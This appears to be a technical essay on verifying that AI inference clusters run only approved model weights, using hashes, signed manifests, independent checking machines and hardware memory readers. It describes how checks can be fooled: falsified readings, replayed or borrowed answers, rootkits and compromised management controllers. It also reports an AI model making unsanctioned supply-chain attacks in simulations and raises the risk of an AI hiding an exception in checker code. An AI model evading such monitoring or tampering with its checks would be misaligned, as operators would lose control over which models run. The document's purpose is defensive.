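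The idea comes from research on cloud storage. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues designed a way for customers to catch a storage company that had thrown away part of their data. They calculated that checking 460 random blocks detects the loss of 1 per cent of a file with a probability above 99 per cent, and this number barely depends on the file's size. The server combines the blocks with tags that the customer computed in advance, and returns a proof of little more than a thousand bits instead of the blocks themselves.

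Sampling is likely to miss a small, targeted edit. If only one block has changed, a machine that reads half the file has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and only a full read is certain to. Liu and Tsai give the general rule that, to keep the same chance of detection, the sample must grow in proportion to N/m, where N is the number of blocks and m the number altered. m can be very small, as in their own edit to the numbers representing a single word. In the 140 GB model, such an edit might touch five blocks. A sample of 4,600 blocks would include at least one of them in about one check in 1,500, and a 99 per cent chance of detection would require reading 60 per cent of the file.

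Ateniese and colleagues deal with small losses by storing the file with an error-correcting code, so the customer can repair damage the sample missed. This works for an archive but does little for a running model, because an altered block can do harm as soon as the host loads it.

A sensible schedule is to sample a few thousand blocks from every host each hour and read every file in full nightly or weekly. The hourly sample catches a swapped model quickly, but a careful edit may go undetected until the full read. The checking machine must choose new blocks at random each time, since an adversary who could predict the choice would leave those blocks unchanged.

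### Was the right file hashed?

Google says that signing a model during training and verifying it before every use protects the user, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". This is a large assumption, because an adversary who controls the machine that writes the final weights can change them just before they are hashed, and every later check will then treat the altered version as authentic.

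In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software. The company then signed the result itself, so customers who checked the signature correctly found it valid. CoSAI cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys, but this better-known part of it did not need a stolen key.

To reduce this risk, two machines under separate administration can each hash the file as it leaves the training cluster, and the operator can refuse to proceed unless the hashes match. This guards against a fault or an intruder on one of the machines, but not against weights that were already wrong when they reached both.

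Testing offers a partial remedy for that. Operators usually evaluate a model before approving it, but the file they test may not be the file that is later signed. CoSAI's framework allows for signed statements of the form "model X has property P", where a hash identifies model X. If the evaluation team signs its results together with the hash of the exact file it tested, the operator can require the manifest to contain the same hash. The operator would then detect a substitution made after the tests. An earlier substitution would go undetected if the altered model passed the tests, which a model with a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase could well do.

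A valid signature shows who vouched for a file. CoSAI says signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on its training. It treats a signature as a claim by a named party. Users decide whose claims to accept, and trust a party less if its claim turns out to be false. An operator who approves models for its own cluster is both signer and user, so it cannot rely on anyone else's reputation.

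### Keys and signers

Anyone who can sign as the operator can approve any model. With a traditional key, that includes anyone who obtains a copy of it. OMS works with hardware devices that sign without releasing the key, so an intruder would need access to the device itself. Sigstore avoids the long-lived key, but an adversary who takes over a release engineer's login account, or the training system's own identity, can obtain a valid certificate in the normal way. In the Kaggle prototype, access controls determined who could sign for an organisation, and such controls need as much protection as a key would.

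The verifier has to know which signer to expect. Sigstore's library has default settings for hashing and signing but deliberately none for verification, where the user must state the identity or key. Without that step, a signature from anyone would pass. For the cluster, the operator should install the expected identity on the checking machine in advance and never read it from the storage that holds the model.

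Requiring several signatures reduces dependence on any one person. Suppose three people hold keys, the checking machine requires two valid signatures, and each signer has an independent 5 per cent chance of being dishonest or hacked. The chance that at least two are dishonest or hacked is about 0.7 per cent. The operator can also still approve models if one key is lost. Software publishers have long regarded this as a demanding standard. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that SLSA, a framework for grading software supply-chain security, put two-party review at its top level.

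The 0.7 per cent figure holds only if the signers are independent. If one engineer prepares the manifest and two colleagues sign whatever hash appears on the screen, only one of the three has checked anything. Each signer should fetch the weights separately, compute the hash on a different machine and compare it with the manifest before signing. For a 140 GB file this takes between a few minutes and about an hour, a small effort for an approval that may cover 1,000 hosts for months.

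Quantised copies need an extra step, because a signature on the smaller file does not show that it came from the approved original. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest listing the hash of the source weights, the settings, the calibration data and the build environment. Independent parties would then repeat the quantisation and post signed reports of a match or mismatch to an append-only log. This is in effect multi-party signing, and it is possible only where quantisation produces identical bytes each time.

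### Withdrawn models and rollback

Suppose the operator approves version 1 of a model, later finds a serious fault and replaces it with version 2. The signature on version 1 is still valid. An adversary can copy version 1 and its original manifest back to a host, and every hash will match.

Kliukovkin identifies this weakness in his design for KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters. A signature check alone accepts anything the approved signer has ever signed, including an older version or a different model. He proposes that the check also specify the model's name and, where possible, its version. He leaves open the question of how to make sure an approval is still current.

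An operator with one cluster can exclude models that are signed but not currently approved more easily than a public platform can. The operator keeps a signed list of the hashes approved today, with a separate list for each host if necessary, and gives each list a serial number and an expiry date. The checking machine ignores a model's signature unless the model's hashes are on the current list. It rejects any list with a lower serial number than the last one it accepted, which prevents a rollback to an old list.

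The expiry date limits a freeze attack, in which an adversary blocks delivery of the new list so that the checking machine keeps using the old one. If lists expire after 24 hours, a withdrawn model can pass the check for at most a day. The machine needs a clock that the adversary cannot set back, and the operator has to issue a fresh list every day even when nothing has changed.

A transparency log does not solve this problem by itself. It never deletes entries, so the record of version 1's approval remains. The operator has to log the withdrawal as a separate event, and the checking machine has to look for that entry.

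If somebody steals a long-lived key, the operator must stop accepting it. Unlike withdrawing a single model, this invalidates all the genuine approvals made with the key. Log entries from before the theft show which manifests the operator can safely sign again with a new key. With Sigstore, the operator has no long-lived key to revoke, but a fraudulent signature made while the certificate was valid still verifies after the certificate expires, so the operator has to remove that model's hash from the current list.

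A large quantum computer could break many of the signature methods now in use, so operators may have to replace all their signatures at short notice. The hashes should remain sound, so an operator can sign the existing manifests with a post-quantum method without rehashing the weights. The operator must first be sure that the manifests are the originals, which is a good reason to keep a copy offline.

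Kliukovkin argues that a model should not start if its signature file is absent, the source of trusted keys is unreachable or the verification program crashes, because an adversary who controls the storage can delete the signature. He accepts that this rule lets the same adversary stop the service from starting. The choice is easier for a nightly check, because treating a missing manifest as a mismatch means the operator must investigate while the host keeps running.

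## The independent machine and its signed software

A correct and current manifest gives no protection if an intruder controls the machine that checks the files against it. The third premise is that this machine has not been compromised, so it must be separate from the hosts it checks and run software that the operator has good reason to trust.

### Why a host cannot certify itself

Suppose an operator logs in to a host and runs the standard SHA-256 program on a weight file. The program reads the file through the operating system and the disk's driver, and its output reaches the operator's screen through the operating system. An intruder with administrator rights can alter the program, the operating system or the driver. The simplest method is to replace the program with one that always prints the approved hash.

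Bringing a clean copy of the program defeats only that trick, because the clean copy still gets its data from the host's operating system. Sending a nonce, a fresh random number that the host must hash together with the file, prevents the host from reusing an old answer. But the host can still compute the right answer from a spare copy of the approved file, which the intruder can store in 140 GB of disk space. The answer therefore shows only that the host has the approved weights, not which weights it is using.

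Each repair relies on a lower layer that the intruder may also control. The operator needs something the intruder cannot change. This could be a protected part of the host's hardware, as in attestation, or a separate machine.

Inspecting the source code of the host's software is not enough. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Ken Thompson, 1984) explains why with an attack on a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the processor can run. Thompson begins with programs that print their own source code, and points out that such a program can carry any amount of extra material. He then shows that a compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. Compilers are often written in the language they translate. To add a symbol for the vertical tab, a programmer first writes into the compiler's source that the symbol means character 11. Once that version is installed,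 the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the installed compiler inserts the number into each new version it compiles.

Thompson's attack combined these two ideas. He altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. A second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes again. He could then restore the original source, and every later compiler built from it would still produce a compromised login program, with "no trace in source anywhere". The same method would work on a program that computes hashes. Thompson added that an attacker could target a loader or a processor's microcode, and that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels.

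According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, Thompson confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his organisation. A colleague discovered it because a bug made the compiler one byte larger each time it compiled itself. Criminals have used similar methods. In *Ken Thompson*, jpluimers (2016) mentions a virus that spread through the Delphi programming system in 2009.

### Tripwire and read-only media

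System administrators faced a practical version of this problem in the early 1990s. Tripwire, released in November 1992, records a hash and other details of every important file on a Unix computer, then regularly recomputes them and reports any differences. Kim and Spafford (1994), in *Experiences with Tripwire*, noted that earlier checks used the computer's own tools to list files and compute checksums, so they could be trusted only if nobody had compromised those tools. Tripwire runs without such helper programs.

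*The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes an installation procedure for administrators who wanted the greatest assurance. The administrator loads a clean operating system onto a machine with no network connection, compiles Tripwire there and builds the database of hashes before anyone else can log in. The administrator then copies the database, the configuration file and Tripwire itself onto read-only media. The database can be public because it contains nothing that would help an intruder, but nobody must be able to change it.

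By 1994 Kim and Spafford had reports of at least seven cases in which Tripwire had alerted administrators to intruders. They also learned of a site that had built its database from a machine its administrators believed was clean, but the intruders had attacked that machine first. An operator who sets up a checking machine by copying a cluster host's disk could make the same mistake.

Read-only media stop an intruder from rewriting the checker, but Tripwire still ran on the computer it was checking and relied on that computer's operating system to load it and supply the files. Many sites had moved partway towards a separate machine, most commonly by keeping the database on a "secure server" that administrators watched more closely than other machines. A separate checking machine also moves the hash computation off the host, though it still needs a way to get the files.

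Kim and Spafford resisted adding an easy way to update the database because they feared it would make administrators careless about where they stored the database. Signing the manifest, the list of approved models, reduces this problem. A list that changes every day is awkward to keep on read-only media, but it can arrive by any route if the checking machine verifies its signature. Only the software and the public key need to stay on media that an intruder cannot write to.

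### What the two machines must not share

A separate computer is independent only if controlling the cluster gives an adversary no control over that computer. The table lists six things that can link the computer to the cluster.

| Shared element | What can go wrong | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | One dishonest person alters a host and the check on it | No one has rights on both |
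| Credentials | A key stolen from the cluster also opens the checking machine | Separate accounts and login service |
| Network reach | An intruder on a host attacks the checking machine directly | No connections accepted from the cluster |
| Build system | One altered compiler or build server corrupts the software of both | A separate build, repeated elsewhere and compared |
| Suppliers | One flaw in a chip or software library works against both | Different makers where possible |
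| AI agents | An agent starts a model and edits the check to hide it | No agent can write to the checking machine, its code or its keys |

Links between the checking machine and the cluster are easy to overlook. If the checking machine runs as a virtual machine on the cluster, whoever administers the physical host controls it. A physically separate server may still share a backup system with the cluster, or have a remote-management board connected to the cluster's network. To find such links, the operator can list every account, device and service that could change a cluster host, then make a similar list for the checking machine. Anything on both lists needs attention.

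A small company may not have enough engineers to give the checking machine its own administrators. It could instead require two people to approve any change to that machine, so that no single employee can alter both it and the systems it checks. Separate credentials and network connections cost less, and they help most against an outside intruder.

Build systems deserve more care now that AI agents work in them. In September 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with something the target will later install. An agent with no access to the checking machine could therefore still compromise it by changing a library that the machine's software uses. Simulated behaviour may not carry over to real work, but keeping agents out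 of one small build system is an easy precaution.

Suppliers are the hardest thing to keep separate between the trusted machine and the hosts, because few companies make server processors. Cankaya, whose design is for rival states, would never have a state rely on a chip it had not made and assembled itself, even after inspection. An operator worried about employees and criminals can accept a commercial processor. It can still choose a different processor family, operating system and hash library from those on the hosts, so that one flaw is less likely to affect both the hosts and the trusted machine.

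### The check from start-up to report

A full run on an independent machine has six steps.

1. Boot from known media. The machine starts from a write-protected drive that the operator prepared on an isolated computer. It has no other drive to start from and keeps no software between runs, so a restart removes anything an intruder has added to memory.
2. Verify each boot stage. Code fixed in the hardware checks the signature on the firmware before running it. The firmware then checks the boot loader, which checks the operating system, which checks the hashing program. If any signature is invalid, the machine stops.
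3. Load the signed manifest. The machine verifies the signature against the signer's identity stored on its own drive, and checks the serial number and expiry date of the list of current approvals.
4. Read the weight files and the other files in the manifest from each host. How the bytes get there without alteration is a separate problem.
5. Compare the hashes. Each host gets one of three results: match, mismatch or unreadable.
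6. Report over a separate line. The machine signs each result together with the host's name, the time and the list's serial number, and sends it to the operator by a connection that doesn't pass through the cluster.

The boot chain depends on the public key, or a hash of it, stored in the hardware. Many servers ship with the manufacturer's and Microsoft's keys and will start a wide range of systems signed with them. The operator should replace these with its own key, or an intruder could boot a different system that has a valid signature. Old versions of the operator's own software, like withdrawn models, also keep their valid signatures, but a hardware counter that can only increase lets the machine refuse any version below a set minimum. Measured boot, a related technique, records which software started but doesn't block any of it.

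The machine keeps nothing between runs, but in the third step it needs the last serial number it accepted so that it can reject an older list. It can store that number in another hardware counter. The computer that receives the reports can also check the serial number in each one.

The separate line matters even though the reports are signed, because an intruder on the cluster's network could still block or delay a report sent over that network, despite being unable to forge one. The receiving computer should expect 1,000 results every night, and the operator should treat a missing report as a failed check.

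### What signed software guarantees

A valid signature on the checking program shows who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. The program can still have a serious flaw, or contain malicious code that somebody inserted before signing, as happened at SolarWinds.

Flaws in the checking program matter because a hostile host controls the data that the program reads. If the program misinterprets a malformed file, the host may be able to take control of the checking machine. Hashing raw bytes requires almost no interpretation, but hashing tensors requires the program to read headers that an adversary may have written. An operator who wants tensor hashes should compute them in a separate, restricted process and use the main program only for plain file hashes.

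People can review the source for malicious code, but Thompson's attack would leave nothing there for them to find. The operator therefore also needs evidence that the finished program was built only from the reviewed source. Two teams can provide this by building the program separately, on machines with different administrators, and comparing the results bit for bit. The comparison exposes a corrupted build server, but not a corrupted compiler that both teams got from the same place.

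David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes diverse double-compiling, a test for a compromised compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should be identical to it. An adversary could pass the test only by planting matching changes in both compilers. A difference may have an innocent cause, so it needs investigation.

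### A compute provider as the checking party

The checking machine can also belong to a different organisation. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a public data trust that would license training data to commercial AI developers in return for a share of their revenue. The trust would first verify that a developer had trained a model only on the trust's data. It would then need to know that the developer was deploying that model, not a version secretly trained further on other data.

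For this last step, the trust would send a hash of the final weights to the compute provider, the company whose machines the developer rents. When the developer set up its service, the provider would hash the weights it received and compare the two hashes. If they differed, the provider would refuse to deploy the model and notify the trust, which would start regulatory action. Unlike a nightly check, this one could stop an unapproved model before it answered any requests.

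Under this arrangement, the developer controls neither the reference hash nor the machine that checks it, and the trust doesn't have to run a data centre. However, Chan and colleagues assume that the provider is a trusted third party. A provider that earns large fees from the developer, or owns part of it, has a reason to overlook a mismatch. The trust could reduce this risk by sending its own auditors to observe some of the checks.

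Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if a developer deploys the model on its own hardware, because the developer would then be checking itself. They suggest that the trust could instead query the deployed model and compare its responses with those of the verified weights. But they think the trust could do little if only the developer holds the final weights, and they call this a limitation of their proposal.

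The same limit applies when an operator owns both the cluster and the checking machine. The operator can detect intruders, employees and agents acting without its permission, but a regulator or customer has no reason to accept the result as evidence about the operator itself. For the result to count as such evidence, an outside party would have to control the checking machine, its signing keys and its connection to the hosts.

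### The checking machine as a target

Concentrating trust in one machine gives an adversary a strong reason to attack it. An intruder who wants to run an unapproved model on 1,000 hosts could try to deceive the check on each host, or could take over the checking machine and make it report a match for all of them.

Recent tests show how capable such an attacker could be. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

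The models started with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. They had to obtain the password hash of the research division's main administrator account. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network kept its corporate, management and research systems in separate administrative domains and had a dedicated workstation for privileged work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A 15.4-hour attack could start after one nightly check and finish before the next.

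Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to alarms. Some Windows protections were off, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

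The target was also a Windows network, and a well-designed checking machine would not belong to one, so the result doesn't show that a model could take over such a machine. It is more worrying for an operator whose checking machine is an ordinary server on the company network, managed through the same login system as everything else. The router error made the test easier, but real networks contain such errors too, and one wrong rule can break a separation that depends on router settings.

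Smaller and better-protected targets may resist attack for longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by a security company on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Because scores rose so much from one model to the next, the Elite result is weak reassurance for a machine meant to last several years. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of capability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

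An adversary may also reach the checking machine through its code. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public, that Claude now writes 90 per cent of Claude's code. If the same practice extends to the checking program, an AI model may write the software meant to detect unauthorised AI models. To hide a deployment, the model would only need to get one subtle exception past review. The 90 per cent figure doesn't show that Claude's code is unsafe.

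### Making the machine harder to attack

The most useful defence is to make the machine do very little. It only has to read bytes, compute hashes, verify signatures and send results, so it needs no web browser, email, remote login or general-purpose tools. Tripwire had about 13,000 lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, one person could review a program of that size in 65 hours, so an operator could realistically have two people read every line and every later change, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

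The operating system is a bigger problem. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, which would take a reviewer about 75 working years at the same speed. A checking machine needs only a small part of the kernel, and a purpose-built system can be smaller still. Cankaya goes furthest in reducing the software, by separating simple, security-critical devices from the powerful computers that analyse evidence. His network monitors would run no software because their circuits would perform a fixed task.

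The machine should also accept no incoming connections. It can start every exchange with a host, and staff can bring software updates on physical media. It still receives 140 TB of data a night from machines that may be hostile, so a flaw in its network driver or file-reading code remains dangerous. If the first host of the night took control of it, the other 999 results could not be trusted. Restarting from read-only media between hosts would remove an intruder who had not altered the firmware, but 1,000 one-minute restarts would add almost 17 hours. Restarting after every 50 hosts adds only 20 minutes, and checking hosts in random order stops an adversary from choosing which results to falsify.

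Using several checking machines makes an unapproved model harder to hide. If any of three machines can raise the alarm, an adversary must control all three. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1 per cent. But if 2 of the 10 percentage points come from a flaw that all three share, the combined chance rises to about 2 per cent, twenty times as high. Buying from different suppliers therefore matters more than adding a fourth identical machine. Cankaya similarly proposes that his monitors come from separate supply chains and check one another's hashes.

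Two extra machines could each sample 4,600 blocks per host instead of reading every file in full, which would add about 90 GB a night to the main machine's 140 TB. They would catch a main machine that falsely reported a match for a completely different model, but would probably miss a small edit. Cankaya wants verification equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Three ordinary servers for 1,000 hosts full of accelerators would easily meet the lower target, so staff time would probably be the main expense.

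All these machines need physical protection, since someone who can open the case can replace the drive or the chip that holds the keys. Cankaya considers tamper-evident seals useful but insufficient, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment. The operator can test the machines by placing an unapproved file on a random host and waiting for the alarm. This test would immediately expose a machine that reports a match for everything, but it would usually miss one that an intruder had altered to ignore a single host, so another machine has to read that host too.

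## How the checking machine reads the cluster's storage and memory

The fourth premise is that the bytes reach the checking machine unaltered. The machine hashes whatever bytes arrive, so if they have been altered, it can report a match for a host that holds a different model. This can happen even if the machine's software is small and carefully reviewed and the machine has no links to the cluster's administrators.

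The checking machine reads the cluster's storage and memory through the measurement channel, which is everything between the stored or loaded bytes and the checking machine. On an ordinary server, a weight file passes through the drive's firmware (the software built into a device), the storage driver, the operating system, a network card and one or more switches. An adversary with enough access can reprogram most of these. Encrypting the connection to the checking machine protects only the last part of this path, because a host that has already swapped the file will encrypt the substitute and deliver it intact.

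### Four kinds of false evidence

A compromised host can deceive the checking machine most directly by returning the wrong data. For example, when the checking machine requests the weight file from host 417, an altered driver there can return a clean copy from elsewhere on the disk. Intruders have long used a similar method in rootkits, which are collections of software that hide an intruder's presence from a machine's administrators. *Copilot*, a 2004 paper by Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, examined twelve Linux rootkits and found that nearly all made the kernel, the core of the operating system, return false or incomplete information to programs that queried it.

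A host can resend an old answer that was true when first given but is now false. For example, if host 417 held the approved model in March and an intruder saved its reply, the host can send the same reply in June with another model on the disk. Evidence can also be stale without an adversary, such as when a check reads a storage replica that stopped synchronising three weeks ago.

A borrowed answer is true and current, but it describes another machine. For example, host 417 could forward the request to host 416, which holds the approved model, and return the reply as its own. Shared storage makes this easier because hundreds of hosts may have permission to read the same approved file.

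A missing answer is harder to interpret, because it often has an innocent cause. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reported a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program that passes on readings such as GPU load and temperature. Attackers could crash the monitoring without logging in, and hundreds of GPU servers were exposed. DCGM Exporter does not hash weights, but an adversary could use a similar attack to stop a hash check from responding.

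If 1 per cent of the 1,000 hosts are down for repairs on a normal night, ten results are missing, and an eleventh attracts little attention. The operator can treat each missing result as a failed check and also disconnect the host from the rest of the cluster until the checking machine has read it. An adversary who blocks the check then also loses most of the use of the host.

### What a nonce proves

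A nonce stops the host from reusing an old answer. The host returns h(n ‖ x), the hash of the nonce n followed by the weight file x, and the checking machine hashes the same nonce followed by its own approved copy of the file.

The nonce has to come before x. SHA-256 processes its input in order, 64 bytes at a time, and carries forward an internal state of only 32 bytes. If the nonce came last, a host could save the state reached at the end of x, delete the file and still answer every later challenge. When the nonce comes first, each new one changes the state from the first 64 bytes onwards, so the host needs all 140 GB for every challenge.

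Each host also needs its own nonce, or one honest host could compute the answer for all the others. The checking machine must therefore hash its approved copy 1,000 times, once for each host. At 2 GB per second for each processor core, one hash takes 70 seconds, so the full set takes about 19 hours on one core or a little over an hour on sixteen. But the hosts send only 32 kB in total, instead of 140 TB. The machine can reduce the work on both sides by requesting a hash of the nonce and a few thousand random blocks, though a sample may miss a small edit.

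A correct reply proves that someone with access to x computed it after the checking machine chose the nonce n. It does not prove that the host uses x, because the host could keep a spare copy just to answer checks, which would take up only 3.5 per cent of a 4 TB drive. It also does not prove that host 417 computed the reply, because host 417 could have passed the nonce to host 416.

Researchers have tried to strengthen such challenges with a time limit. Petroni and colleagues describe two systems in which a host must run a verification procedure within a calculated time. A compromised host will probably either give the wrong result or take too long to forge the right one. Setting the limit requires detailed knowledge of the host's hardware, including the size of its processor cache. In one of the systems, the exchange took 7.93 seconds on a 133 MHz Pentium, which apparently could respond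 to little else for most of that time.

Time limits are less useful for weight files, because a host that fetches the data from another host's memory may reply sooner than one that reads its own drive. Reading a 4 KB block from a solid-state drive takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond, and fetching the same block from another host's memory over a fast cluster network can take less.

### What each route still trusts

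A nonce leaves the host's own software in charge of the reading. The other routes avoid that software, but each depends on something else.

| Route | What the operator still has to trust | What the reading usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the host | The operating system, the drivers and everything below them | Whatever that software hides |
| Attaching the drive or a storage replica | The drive's firmware, or the storage system | Weights already in memory, and drives nobody attached |
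| Management controller | The controller's firmware and login system | Accelerator memory |
| Separate card on the server's bus | The card, and the hardware settings that decide which memory it can read | Processor caches and accelerator memory |
| Copying the traffic that loads the weights | The position of the taps and the completeness of the copy | Loads from a local drive or from host memory |

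Requesting the data from the host is the easiest method, and it will catch most accidental problems, such as a corrupt disk or an update nobody registered. However, the operator still has to trust the host, even with better monitoring software. Many Linux monitoring tools use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that the kernel verifies such a program only when it loads, and that someone can alter it in memory afterwards. A tool that relies on the altered program will show false data.

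Attaching a host's drive to the checking machine avoids relying on the host's operating system. Staff can remove the drive, or they can restart the host from a clean system image and read the drive through that, though the second method requires trusting the host's firmware. Reading 140 GB at 3 GB per second takes 47 seconds, during which the host does no useful work. Pulling 1,000 drives every night is impractical, but an operator could pull the drives of ten random hosts a week and compare the results with those from the usual route. If an adversary has altered 50 hosts, this audit has about a 40 per cent chance of finding one in the first week and about 87 per cent within four weeks. If the adversary has altered only one host, the weekly chance is 1 per cent.

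A removed drive can still give false evidence, because its own processor and firmware could in principle return one set of blocks to the host and another to the checking machine. If the host encrypts its drives, the checking machine also needs the key, because the raw blocks will not match the manifest. The machine then has to work out which blocks belong to which file, using a file system that an adversary may have written. Storing the weights in a separate partition as one plain run of blocks, with a hash tree beside it, avoids most of the need to interpret that file system.

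When all 1,000 hosts load weights from one shared storage system, the checking machine can read the single copy in 14 seconds at 10 GB per second. This is far less work than reading 1,000 separate copies, but it does not check any copies that hosts keep on their own drives. It also relies on the storage system returning the same bytes to every reader, so the checking machine should sometimes use the same interface and kind of account as an ordinary host. The storage system then cannot easily distinguish it from a host.

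### Management controllers

Most servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer on the motherboard that lets staff restart the server, view its screen or reinstall its operating system remotely, even when the main processor is off. According to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, the controller's firmware runs outside the host operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources. This access, through hardware the hosts already have, makes the controller attractive for an out-of-band check. However, many controllers are slow, with a network port of one gigabit per second that needs about 19 minutes to carry 140 GB, and some cannot read the drives directly.

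The same access makes the controller a valuable target. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC SPx controller software that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. AMI gave it the maximum severity score, 10.0. On 25 June CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. It was the first management controller flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives a deadline of 16 July to apply the vendor's fixes or, if none are available, stop using the product.

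CISA's listing shows that attackers break into controllers, but not that anyone has used one to falsify a file check, which would take more work than getting past a login. Eclypsium's undated article *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* warns that a backdoor in the controller of an NVIDIA DGX server, a machine built for AI work, could control all the software on the server, including language models. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the technical claim fits Censys's description of the controller's access.

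If an operator reads all 1,000 hosts through one make of controller, every result depends on the same firmware. Putting the controllers on their own network and installing fixes promptly reduces the risk. It is safer still to use the controllers as a second route and compare their readings with those from the first.

### Copilot and other cards on the bus

A separate card gives the operator hardware that the host's maker did not supply and that the host's software need not control. Petroni and colleagues built one called Copilot (unrelated to Microsoft's AI assistant) to detect rootkits. It was a small computer on a card that plugged into the host's PCI bus, which connects devices such as network cards to the rest of the machine. Devices on this bus can read and write the host's memory without going through the processor, a method called direct memory access (DMA).

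1. While the administrators believed the host was clean, the card hashed the kernel's code, the code of any modules the kernel had loaded, and the table of addresses through which programs call the kernel.
2. Every 30 seconds it used DMA to fetch the same regions of memory and hashed them again.
3. It reported any difference over its own cable to a separate laptop. An administrator then decided whether a legitimate change or a rootkit was responsible.
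4. The laptop also expected regular reports from the card, so it could alert the administrator if an intruder had switched off the host or kept resetting the bus.

The host needed no new software, and in its most independent mode the card could block the host's attempts to reconfigure it. Copilot detected all twelve rootkits, each within 30 seconds of installation. A busy web server on the host lost 0.84 per cent of its throughput with checks every 30 seconds, 3.8 per cent with checks every five seconds, and 13.5 per cent with continuous checking.

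These results are good, but the test was easy because the rootkits were publicly known programs designed to deceive software on the host, not a card reading its memory. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that Copilot watched only one of the kernel's many address tables, which left "many opportunities for clever rootkits to pass unnoticed". Copilot also took its reference hashes from a running kernel, so it would have accepted a rootkit already present, much as Tripwire did at the site that built its database after a break-in.

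A rootkit could also alter the kernel and repair it between two checks, so Petroni and colleagues suggested making the intervals random. If checks come at random, on average every 30 seconds, and each alteration lasts ten seconds, the chance of catching any one alteration is 1 − e^(−10/30), or about 28 per cent. The chance of catching at least one of ten is 96 per cent. The same calculation applies to hashing weight files daily. If an adversary swaps the file for eight hours every night, a check at noon every day never catches the swap, but checks at random times, on average once a day, have a 28 per cent chance of catching each one.

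Copilot could not pause the processor or inspect its registers, and it would have missed malicious code that stayed in the processor's cache. Petroni and colleagues thought it would be hard for code to stay hidden this way. In 2007 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed that a compromised host could give a hardware memory reader a false view of memory while the processor kept using the real contents. A separate card is much harder to deceive than a program on the host, but its readings can still be wrong.

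Hashing weights this way would be harder than hashing a kernel. Linux kernel memory always stays in place, and the card can locate much of it with simple arithmetic. A 140 GB model in host memory can be spread over 34 million pages of 4 KB each, in any order, and the system may move some of them to disk. To read the pages in order, the card would have to follow address tables that the host's kernel maintains, which a compromised kernel could falsify. Copilot also read only main memory, whereas a modern server does most of its computing with weights held in accelerator memory.

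A card may be more useful for checking the kernel and the drives. Jesus Molina, who co-wrote the Copilot paper, had earlier used the same hardware to request blocks from a host's disks and search the file systems for changes made by rootkits. The group proposed putting this disk monitor and Copilot's memory monitor on one card. The disk monitor could hash the approved model's weight files while the memory monitor checked for kernel changes that might falsify other readings.

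Later designs vary the hardware and the timing of the checks. *Method and system for monitoring system memory integrity*, a 2015 patent by Arbaugh, Fraser and colleagues, describes a version that uses a coprocessor in place of a card. *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, describes running the checks on a coprocessor that Intel already builds into its machines. This saves buying 1,000 cards, but the operator has to trust Intel's firmware. *KI-Mon*, by Lee, Moon and colleagues, proposes a monitor that responds to events in the host's memory instead of waiting for the next scheduled check, which leaves an adversary less time to make a change and undo it.

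### Copying the traffic that loads the weights

When a host loads a model from shared storage, the checking machine can tap the transfer. An optical splitter in the cable sends part of the light to the host and part to the checking machine, which reassembles the file and hashes it. Unlike a direct read of the storage system, this check covers the bytes sent to the host, so it would catch a storage system that kept a clean copy for inspectors and sent other weights to the hosts. Similar taps can record a model's inputs and outputs so that someone can later recompute the outputs.

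A splitter copies network traffic without using software, so an intruder cannot reprogram it. Many network switches can also copy traffic to a spare port, which is cheaper, but whoever administers the switch can turn the copying off or exclude a host. The checking machine cannot read encrypted storage traffic without the keys.

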